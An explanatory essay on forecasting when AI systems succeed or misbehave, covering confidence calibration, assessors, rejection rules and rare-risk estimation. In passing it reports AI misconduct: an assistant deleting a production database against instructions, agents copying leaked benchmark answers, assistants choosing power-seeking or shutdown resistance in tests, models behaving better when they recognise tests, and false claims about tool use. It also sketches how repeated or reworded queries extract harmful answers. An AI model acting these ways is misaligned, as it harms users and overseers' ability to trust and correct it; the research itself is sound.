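The probability of a language model's whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token. This product can serve as a forecast of whether the answer is right, but it measures how likely the model was to choose those exact words. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" 60% of the time, "The capital is Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. The reply "Canberra" has a probability of only 60%, although the model names the right city 90% of the time. The product is useless for long answers. A report of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a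 total probability of about 0.004%, even if every sentence in it is true. Token probabilities therefore work best for short answers in a fixed format.

Users can also ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer. Training shapes this rating like any other text the model writes, and it need not match the token probabilities. Early results were poor. When Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, appeared in early 2025, Scale Labs reported calibration errors above 80% for models that answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, which means the models must have given very high confidence ratings to most of their wrong answers.

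Another option is to ask a model the same question several times and compare its answers. In a comparison of confidence signals described earlier, this was more than twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. It would catch many of the errors in Humanity's First Exam, where a model is often right on one attempt and wrong on the next, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

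An estimate of whether the model will succeed would be most useful before it starts work, but that is also when the estimate is hardest to get right, because the model has not yet met any obstacles. Zhou and colleagues think that uncertainty estimates for single tokens or actions cannot reliably predict whether a whole task will succeed.

In the exam study by Li and colleagues, models rated how difficult questions would be for human students. The Decoder reports that these ratings were barely better than chance at predicting which questions the models themselves would get wrong, and attributes this to a lack of self-reflection. But if people and models find different questions hard, even perfect ratings would poorly predict the models' own errors. A fairer test would be to ask each model how likely it is to answer correctly.

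### How agents rate their own work

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents more directly how confident they were that they had completed a task correctly. They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, calculations and work with files, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes or cancels flights for a simulated customer. Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, it received a full record of its actions and some questions to consider, such as whether it had run into errors and how clear the task was. It then had to reply with a single number from 0 to 100. If the software couldn't read a number in the reply, the software estimated one from the number of errors in the run.

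Other methods may be better, but Rabanser and colleagues regard them as impractical for ordinary users. The companies behind leading models generally don't give users access to token probabilities or internal activity. A separate predictor needs training data with known outcomes, and using a second model to review each attempt takes extra time and money. Their own method produces a rating only after the work is over. A company can use the rating to decide whether to accept an agent's report, but it would not have prevented an incident they recount, in which an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against instructions.

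Newer models are better calibrated, but their discrimination has improved only on the customer-service tasks. Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both the customer-service tasks and GAIA. On GAIA, calibration and discrimination both got slightly worse as tasks became harder, though this varied a lot between models.

Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from faulty test tasks. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, which improved the agents' measured calibration more than any other part of their reliability. The sample is small, so a few tasks can noticeably change an agent's score.

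According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results online, agents could cheat on GAIA by finding the correct answers in a file on their own computer or in copies of the benchmark on the web. An agent that copies the right answer is correct and justifiably confident, so these leaks can make agents seem better at judging their own answers than they are. The team closed the loopholes before producing the final results.

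The tracker shows that the two abilities have developed unevenly. In late November 2026, the agents' calibration scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but their AUROCs ranged only from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks but tied for the lowest AUROC, so its stated confidence barely helped identify the 20% it got wrong.

Twelve of the 15 agents got worse Brier scores than they would have by reporting their average success rate as their confidence on every task. The three exceptions completed between 67% and 75% of their tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.19. The comparison is slightly unfair because an agent's average on a new set of tasks isn't available to it in advance, but a company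 that has tested the agent has that figure and could use it instead.

These results are somewhat dated. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover later ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Conflicting aims and inside information

Zhou and colleagues object on principle to relying on a system's predictions of its own performance. Developers who train one model both to do a job and to predict how well it will do it may have to sacrifice some of one ability for the other. If users also give higher ratings to answers that sound confident, training on those ratings will make the model sound confident whether or not it is right. Zhou and colleagues cite research that identifies this kind of feedback loop as a main cause of deception and manipulation by AI systems. They also note that language models were becoming better calibrated until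 further training on human preferences made their calibration significantly worse.

Developers could avoid this conflict by using a proper scoring rule to reward a model for accurate confidence, which would penalize exaggeration. Rabanser and colleagues think the improvement in calibration suggests that developers are already working on it deliberately. However, this reward requires knowing whether the answer was right. Where nobody can check, as with advice whose effects take years to appear, a confident tone may still get the model better ratings.

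One argument for self-assessment is that a system has information about its own calculations that no outsider has. The best evidence for this in *Predictable artificial intelligence* is a test of four versions of GPT-3 on data wrangling, which means turning messy data into a consistent format. The researchers compared the models' own probabilities with the forecasts of a small assessor that used only the features of the task and the model.

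| Version of GPT-3 | Average accuracy | Brier score of the model's own estimate | Brier score of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 52% | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Babbage | 58% | 0.116 | 0.141 |
| Curie | 63% | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Davinci | 69% | 0.096 | 0.125 |

The models' own estimates were better than the assessor's in all four cases, and the largest model's was the best. But the comparison favours the models, because their estimates were available only after they had produced an answer, while the assessor made its forecast without running them. Some of the forecasting was also easy for both, because accuracy varied widely with the number of worked examples in the prompt. Knowing that a model usually fails without examples and succeeds with ten is enough to make fairly good forecasts.

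Predictors outside the model can draw on the records of other AI systems. They can also predict safety, cost or user satisfaction, whereas a model's own confidence usually concerns only whether it will perform well, as Zhou and colleagues note.

The agents' self-ratings do not show how much an agent's special access to itself improves their accuracy. Each agent reread a record of its own work, which another model could also have read. If that model rated the work just as accurately, the agent's special access would be adding nothing.

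A company can adjust an agent's stated confidence by checking it against past results. If the agent has been right on only 60% of the tasks for which it reported 90% confidence, the company can treat the next report of 90% as 60%. This corrects the calibration but cannot improve discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong.

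## How well do separately built predictors work, and how are they used?

An assessor, a predictor built separately from the system whose success it forecasts, can be far smaller than that system.

### Building an assessor

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes the assessor that did slightly worse than GPT-3's own estimates. It predicts whether a language model, given a few worked examples in its prompt, will reformat a spreadsheet entry correctly, for example by turning "Jul 2nd, 2019" into "02/07/19".

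The researchers started with about 232,000 records of attempts by four versions of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. The attempts covered 119 tasks involving dates, email addresses, phone numbers and similar data. Each attempt scored 1 if the output matched the right answer exactly and 0 otherwise.

Next, the researchers described each attempt using only information available before the model runs. They used simple text searches to answer 54 yes-or-no questions about each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contains an "@" or starts with a digit. They also included the number of worked examples and the model's size and type.

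They set aside about 38,000 records for testing. If an entry was in the test set for one model, they kept it out of the training set for every other model. Otherwise the assessor could have learned from one model's failure that an entry was hard, and then received credit for predicting another model's failure on it.

They trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on the other 194,000 records. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to place an attempt in a group of similar past attempts, and the results in the 100 groups determine the forecast. One forecast takes about 1,400 comparisons, while a large language model performs billions of calculations for every token.

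On the test entries, the assessor's AUROC for GPT-3 was 0.92. Its Brier score was 0.135, compared with 0.110 for the models' own estimates. About three-quarters of that gap came from poor calibration, which the researchers think they could reduce by adjusting the assessor's probabilities afterwards.

Part of this success comes from knowing that large models do better than small ones. When the researchers removed all information about which model was making the attempt, the AUROC over all the models fell from about 0.92 to 0.87. Another early study, by Zhou and colleagues, shows this more clearly for the agents in the Animal-AI Olympics. Forecasting the overall success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.248. Forecasting each agent's own success rate lowered it to 0.176. Adding all the task features lowered it only to 0.148, and three of them, including the size and distance of the reward,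 were enough to reach 0.154. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from knowing which agent was taking part. That helps with choosing an agent, but anyone who has already chosen one needs to know which tasks it will fail.

### Describing questions by what they demand

Whether an entry contains an "@" is irrelevant to most other tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates the demands of any written question on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+.

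In a classic psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Length has its own scale because ten easy sums require no more mathematical ability than one but offer ten chances to make a mistake. Unusualness has one because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. A 19th feature is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

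GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with examples for every level. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 across the scales, where 1 is perfect.

Fifteen language models from the OpenAI, Llama and DeepSeek families then answered all the questions. The study defines a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding many hard questions to the test would lower the model's accuracy but should leave its ability unchanged.

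Comparing abilities with demands also suggests why a model fails. If a question rates 4 for logical reasoning and the model's ability is 2, weak reasoning is the likely cause. Benchmark names are much less informative. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands more.

To make numerical forecasts, the researchers trained a separate random forest for each model on the 19 features. Since each forest covers only one model, none of its success can come from telling strong models from weak ones. The researchers compared this approach with a random forest that used embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise the words in a question) and with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Training took four seconds for the forest that used the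 19 features and 300 hours for the fine-tuned model, though on different hardware.

The table gives results for new questions from familiar tasks, tasks left out of the training data, and whole benchmarks left out. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Test questions | Measure | Demands | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
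| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor separates successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned model does, and its calibration error is about a quarter as large. It separates them better than the fine-tuned model only on unfamiliar tasks, where all three assessors get worse but the demand-based one declines the least.

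### Why demand levels transfer better

An assessor trained on words can learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. If all the training questions with chemical formulas are very hard, it may learn to predict failure on any question with a formula, and then be wrong about an easy chemistry quiz. By contrast, a rating of 4 for quantitative reasoning should mean the same in chemistry as in finance. An assessor trained on such ratings also uses only 19 features, which leaves less room for accidental patterns, and the researchers found that six of them work nearly as well as the full set.

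However, the study doesn't show that the demand-based assessor does better because people can interpret its ratings. It may do better partly because GPT-4o, which read and rated every question, is much more capable than the rival Llama-3.1-8B model. One way to find out would be to have GPT-4o turn each question into 19 numbers that people can't interpret and see whether those transfer equally well.

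The ratings also add to the cost. The four seconds of training don't include the time to produce them, and each new question needs 18 ratings before the assessor can make a forecast. If the base system is cheap to run, letting it answer the question may cost less than making the forecast.

The embedding-based assessor's AUROC of 0.480 on unfamiliar benchmarks is slightly worse than chance, and for Llama-3.1-405B it was only 0.389. The design of the test may be partly responsible. Leaving out a hard benchmark makes the remaining questions easier on average, so an assessor that finds no useful pattern will overestimate success on the missing benchmark. Leaving out an easy benchmark has the opposite effect. When researchers pool these forecasts, hard questions can therefore have higher predicted success than easy ones.

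### Rejecting instances in advance

The simplest use of an assessor is a rejection rule, which withholds an instance from the base system if the predicted chance of success is below a threshold. *Reject Before You Run* tried a threshold of 1% on GPT-3's attempts in the test set, with these results:

| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
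| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

Without the rule, GPT-3's accuracy is 13,707 / 24,825 = 55.2%. With the rule, it is 13,481 / 19,485 = 69.2%. The rule prevents 5,114 / 11,118 = 46% of the failures and sacrifices 226 / 13,707 = 1.6% of the correct answers. (The paper says about 1.5%, and gives a total of 24,604 attempts, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Under this rule, GPT-3 gives 226 fewer correct answers, but it skips more than a fifth of the work and avoids 5,114 wrong answers that people would otherwise have to find and fix. People would still have to check every accepted answer, because 31% of them are wrong.

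The counts also show that the assessor underestimated the chance of success for the attempts it rejected. It gave each of them less than a 1% chance, so if it were calibrated, it would have rejected at most about 53 correct answers, but it rejected more than four times that many.

The best threshold depends on how much harm mistakes do. If wrong answers do no harm and a right answer is worth 100 times what it costs to run the model, the model is worth running whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If a wrong answer does nine times as much damage as a right answer does good, and running the model costs almost nothing, the threshold should be 90%, where the expected benefit (0.9 × 1) equals the expected damage (0.1 × 9).

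Such rules are much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied them in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and showed in 1970 how the error rate falls as a machine rejects more instances. If the probabilities are right, such a rule makes the fewest errors possible for a given number of rejections. Later researchers called the approach selective prediction. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed the trade-off between coverage (the share of instances a system accepts) and risk (its error rate on those instances).

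They proved that a system can sometimes learn to make no errors on the cases it accepts. Suppose a car succeeds whenever a road's windingness is below some fixed but unknown limit. It has succeeded on roads with a windingness of up to 40 and failed on roads of 60 or more. We can then be certain that it will succeed below 40 and fail above 60, but we should make no forecast in between. More journeys will narrow the gap. This certainty requires that the fixed limit exists and that luck plays no part, which is rarely true of AI systems.

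Traditional rejection rules rely on the system's own confidence in its answer, so the system has to run first. An assessor removes that need.

### How much must a user reject?

In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues score each pair of language model and assessor. They raise the threshold for accepting answers until no more than 20%, 10% or 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the score is the share of questions the pair still accepts. Assessors may use the question and the model's internal activity as it processes the question, but not the model's answer.

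Their first results cover 41 language models. They built 12 assessors for each model by combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and tested them on other MMLU-Pro questions and on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

Most of the assessors performed close to chance, with AUROCs around 0.5, and the best reached only about 0.7. The leading pairs accepted a good share of the MMLU-Pro questions when users tolerated 20% errors, but far fewer at 10% and 5%, and almost none at stricter limits.

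The most accurate model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. With a perfect assessor, it could meet the 5% error limit by rejecting only 21% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, that would leave 75 correct answers and four wrong ones, an error rate of about 5%. With an assessor that gives every question the same forecast, it would have to reject them all.

Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs performed best. The ranking also changed with the error limit, so a company can't assume that the best pair at a 20% limit is also the best for work that tolerates only 5%.

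Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the largest errors of one of the best pairs, which used a version of GPT-4o. The assessor overestimated the language model's performance on short questions that looked simple and underestimated it on very long ones, many of them about law or engineering. They attribute these surprises to the language model and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. But the assessor may have relied on length as a sign of difficulty. If so, features that capture difficulty better could have prevented some of these errors.

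These results look much worse than ADeLe's AUROC of 0.84, perhaps partly because the two studies used different mixtures of questions. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions in an easy task correctly and 35% of those in a hard task, and a test draws half of its questions from each. An assessor that can identify only which task a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.83 on the mixture but 0.5 on each task alone.

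ADeLe's 63 tasks range from simple questions about dates to planning chemical syntheses, so some of its discrimination probably comes from telling tasks apart. The results of the embedding-based assessors support this explanation, since they reached 0.805 on ADeLe's familiar tasks but no more than about 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, where all the questions come from one benchmark. A company that uses a model for one kind of work should expect results closer to PredictaBoard's, unless its assessor has better information about individual instances.

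### Choosing among models

People can also use assessors for routing, which means deciding which model should do a job. In one example in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a team has four language models with different prices. For each spreadsheet entry, the team wants the cheapest model that will get the answer right, and it leaves the entry to a person if no model is likely to succeed.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one does no harm. A small model costs 0.1 cents per answer and a large one costs 2 cents. On an easy entry, the assessors predict a 90% chance of success for the small model and 97% for the large one. The expected gains are 8.9 and 7.7 cents, so the small model is the better choice. On a harder entry, the chances are 30% and 85% and the gains are 2.9 and 6.5 cents, so the large model is better. Zhou and colleagues suggest using forecasts in the same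 way to set a model's thinking time, so that it doesn't reason for 100 seconds when five will be enough.

When a team picks the model with the highest forecast, that forecast tends to be too high. If five models each have a 70% chance of success, and their forecasts have independent errors of typically 10 percentage points, the highest forecast will average about 82%, but the chosen model will still succeed only 70% of the time. A team that wants to know how well its routing works should therefore measure the results of the chosen models instead of relying on the forecasts it used to choose them.

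Routing doesn't always need a separate forecast for each model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that many routers directly select the model most likely to succeed. That may be enough for low-risk work, but it doesn't tell users whether even the best model is good enough.

### Defining an operating range

A rejection rule handles instances one at a time, while an operating range describes all the conditions in which people should use a system. Zhou and colleagues call it a "validity envelope". They define it as the largest part of the ecosystem, $\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma}$, that meets two conditions:

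$$\mathbb{V}(\hat p,\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma}) \geq \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\langle i,s,u\rangle \sim \mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma},\; v \sim p}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid \langle i,s,u\rangle),\, v\big)\right] \leq \sigma$$

The number $\omega$ (omega) is the lowest acceptable average validity, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the highest acceptable average prediction error. The other symbols mean the same as they do in the formulas for expected validity and unpredictability.

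The first condition uses the predicted validity, $\hat p$, rather than the true validity, so an overconfident assessor could meet it easily. The second condition is meant to catch this. Suppose an assessor forecasts certain success in fog, where the car succeeds 80% of the time. The forecast satisfies any $\omega$, but its Brier score is 0.2, so it fails the second condition if $\sigma$ is 0.05.

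Both conditions apply to averages, so a range can meet them while including journeys that are likely to fail. The simplified car A, for example, always succeeds on straight roads and succeeds on 25% of winding ones. Let $\omega$ be 90% and $\sigma$ be 0.05. Straight roads alone meet both conditions, but so does a range in which 13% of the journeys are on winding roads, because the average predicted success is just above 90% and the average Brier score is only 0.024. The definition requires the largest possible range, so the range includes these winding journeys, even though the car fails on three-quarters of them. Owners who want to protect every passenger should apply the limits to each type of road separately, or set a minimum chance of success for each journey.

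The two limits also have to be compatible. If a car succeeds on a random 90% of its journeys, the best possible forecast has a Brier score of 0.09. The car meets the 90% requirement everywhere, but it has no operating range if $\sigma$ is 0.05.

Finally, checking the second condition requires real results. If the owners have never recorded a journey in fog, they can calculate what the assessor predicts for one, but not how wrong that prediction is.

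### Self-driving cars at the edge of their range

Makers of self-driving cars already use a similar idea, called the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as particular areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Engineers usually define it in broad categories before the cars go into service, while an assessor can estimate the chance of success for each journey.

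An example shows why the boundaries of such a domain matter. Suppose a company's driverless cars operate on both city streets and freeways, and several drive into a construction closure on a freeway. The company then pauses all freeway rides but continues rides on city streets.

The pause is a very broad rejection rule, because it also rules out freeway trips that would have gone well. Its advantage is that anyone can check beforehand whether a route uses a freeway, while a closure may appear after the car has set off. An assessor with live information about roadworks might reject far fewer trips, but it could still miss an unreported closure. A car already on a freeway can't decline the task the way a chatbot can decline to answer, so it also needs a safe way to stop when conditions change during the journey.

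### When conditions change

An assessor's main weakness is its reliance on past records. ADeLe's results show that on new kinds of question, its predictions can worsen much more for some systems than for others. The demand-based assessor's AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on unfamiliar benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* offers two explanations for why the assessor predicts less well on new benchmarks than on familiar ones. The 20 benchmarks leave gaps, so a new one may combine demands in ways that are missing from the assessor's training data. They also contain too few very hard questions. The best models still succeed fairly often on questions rated 5, so the records contain little evidence about where these models start to fail. The researchers expect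 that broader and harder questions would make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

The lack of hard questions is a bigger problem for today's models, which are much stronger than o1. *Nature* published the study in 2026, but the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, still shows ability profiles for only the original 15 models. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5 also does better than standard models on reasoning, but doesn't say how well an assessor predicts its mistakes. The evidence for ADeLe's forecasts therefore comes from models that are now well behind the best.

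Microsoft also says that ADeLe predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 preprint correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate. The 88% is a real improvement if the two figures are comparable. However, it is so close to the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, that Microsoft may have described an AUROC as accuracy.

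The low calibration errors on unfamiliar material may also understate the error on individual benchmarks. If an assessor is 20 percentage points too optimistic about one new benchmark and 20 points too pessimistic about another, the errors can cancel out when researchers pool the results. A company that uses the assessor only for the kind of work in one of those benchmarks would get the full 20-point error.

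Updates to the base system also cause problems, because the old records describe the previous version. Building a new assessor with ADeLe's method requires running the updated model on thousands of questions and marking its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to assessors that share information across many models, which reduces the number of questions each new model has to answer. These assessors still rely on the new model failing on roughly the same kinds of questions as earlier ones.

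One safeguard is to compare forecasts with results after deployment. If an assessor accepts 1,000 instances with an average forecast of 95%, we should expect about 50 failures, and anything from 36 to 64 would be normal. Eighty failures would be strong evidence that something has changed. However, this method detects a change only after the failures have happened, and it works only if somebody checks whether each result was right.

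Another safeguard is to reject instances that look very different from the training records, whatever the assessor predicts. This can catch untested kinds of request, but it will also reject many that are new but harmless. It also can't detect a change in something the records leave out, such as a worn sensor in a car when the records cover only roads and weather.

Rejection can also hide an assessor's mistakes. If an assessor wrongly forecasts failure on all winding roads and the owners never take the car there, they will collect no new results that could correct the forecast. Making a few of the rejected trips anyway would reveal the mistake, but that is sensible only where a failure would do little harm.

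## Can safety be anticipated as well as performance?

Safety is harder to anticipate than performance, partly because dangerous answers can be too rare to appear in tests. A language model that gets 30% of exam questions wrong produces about 300 failures in a test of 1,000 questions, which is enough for an assessor to learn from. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies, a test of the same size has a 99% chance of containing none, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would give about 1,000 such answers daily. Some users also seek harmful answers deliberately and keep trying until they get one, whereas wrong exam answers are accidental. A model that recognises a safety test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use.

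### The worst query out of 100,000

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. For each query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by repeating the query many times or, for one particular harmful sentence, by calculating its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. They then measure how the highest $p$ rises as they test more queries, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected in real use.

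The trend is easiest to extend after converting each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or small values, shows that the maximum of many independent random numbers usually follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. Under this assumption, the share $S(x)$ of queries whose score is above a high value $x$ is

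$$S(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants to be estimated from the test. The approximation works because $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ is almost equal to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. To find the score $\psi_n$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds, we set the share equal to $1/n$ and take logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{n} = e^{-(\psi_n-\mu)/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = \mu + \beta \log n$$

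The score therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. (Jones and colleagues write the line as $\log S = a\psi + b$. Their printed solution has the wrong sign in front of $b$, and should be $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$.) Converting the score back into a probability gives

$$-\log p_n = e^{-\psi_n} = e^{-\mu}\, n^{-\beta}$$

so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor.

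Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. In base 10, $-\log p$ is 4 and 3 respectively, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 3/4. For 10,000 queries we expect 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.6%. For 100,000 we expect 1.69, or about 2%. Assuming that the probability keeps rising tenfold would instead give a forecast of 10%. Two points are very few for fitting a line, and Jones and colleagues use the ten highest scores in each test.

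The reason given for expecting a Gumbel distribution is only an analogy with how a language model's errors shrink as it trains for longer. The case for the method therefore depends on how good its forecasts are.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across these settings and four models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were that close.

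The average error across the first set of forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of the forecasts were within tenfold, the others must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny because they concerned one exact sentence, so the forecasts were still off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A developer who wants to avoid a false sense of security will prefer forecasts that are too high to ones that are too low, but forecasts that tend to be too high are still biased. In another of the paper's experiments, the overestimates grew as the forecasts looked further ahead.

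Jones and colleagues also tried counting any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information, which is closer to what matters in practice. They looked at cases where no test query had more than a 50% chance of success but a later query did. The method gave warning in 75% of these cases, though this figure does not measure false alarms.

In another experiment, without attackers, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then measured how often each assistant chose to seek power or resist being shut down in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. However, an assistant that picks a bad option in a questionnaire may not act that way in real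 work.

Jones and colleagues also found that an attacker who makes enough queries can be almost certain of getting a harmful answer, even when no single query is likely to produce one.

### Learning from an unsafe copy

Asking a model every question thousands of times takes a lot of computation, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did it for 313 harmful questions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to find out what ordinary tests miss. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times.

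Angell and colleagues then found a cheaper way to estimate these probabilities. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They collect answers from this version and correct for the fact that the real model is less likely to give them. This is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. With $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the estimated probability of harm is

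$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer under the real model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those. The estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. If testers had taken 500 answers from the real model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

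The method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a million, because 10,000 ordinary answers would almost never reveal a risk that small. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Angell and colleagues tested it on fairly small open models that answer without reasoning first.

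In their most worrying result, rewording a question could greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. An AI model rewrote each question 25 times without trying to get around any safeguards. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully, but the worst rewording raised it to 19%. A tester who tries one wording of each question therefore learns little about the risk from users who phrase it differently.

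Testing many wordings of a question helps predict risk. Angell and colleagues used the risks of 30% of the reworded questions to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were quite accurate. But they seem to have split the questions at random, in which case most of the remaining 70% closely resembled questions in the first group. Predictions for entirely new subjects would probably be less accurate.

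### Replaying old conversations

Some kinds of misconduct are common enough to count directly, provided the test resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine include made-up facts and false claims to have finished a task. The share of replies with each kind of misconduct is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grading model measures the real rate.

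The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It replayed some of them and used others to check the forecasts. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts could not have been fitted to the results, but they came too late to influence the decision to release the model.

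Williams and colleagues first tested whether the replays could predict if each kind of misconduct would become more or less common. They compared the replays with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers only forbidden content. Across the three newer models, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test did so in seven (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist content from either the old model or the new one.

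The 92% is based on only 13 cases, four of which concern GPT-5.4. The replays got all four right, and the usual test got two. With smaller changes included, the replays got 20 of 27 right and the usual test got 16.

The replays also predict the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its real rates and with the real rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, all per 100,000 replies.

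| Misconduct | Forecast from replays | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
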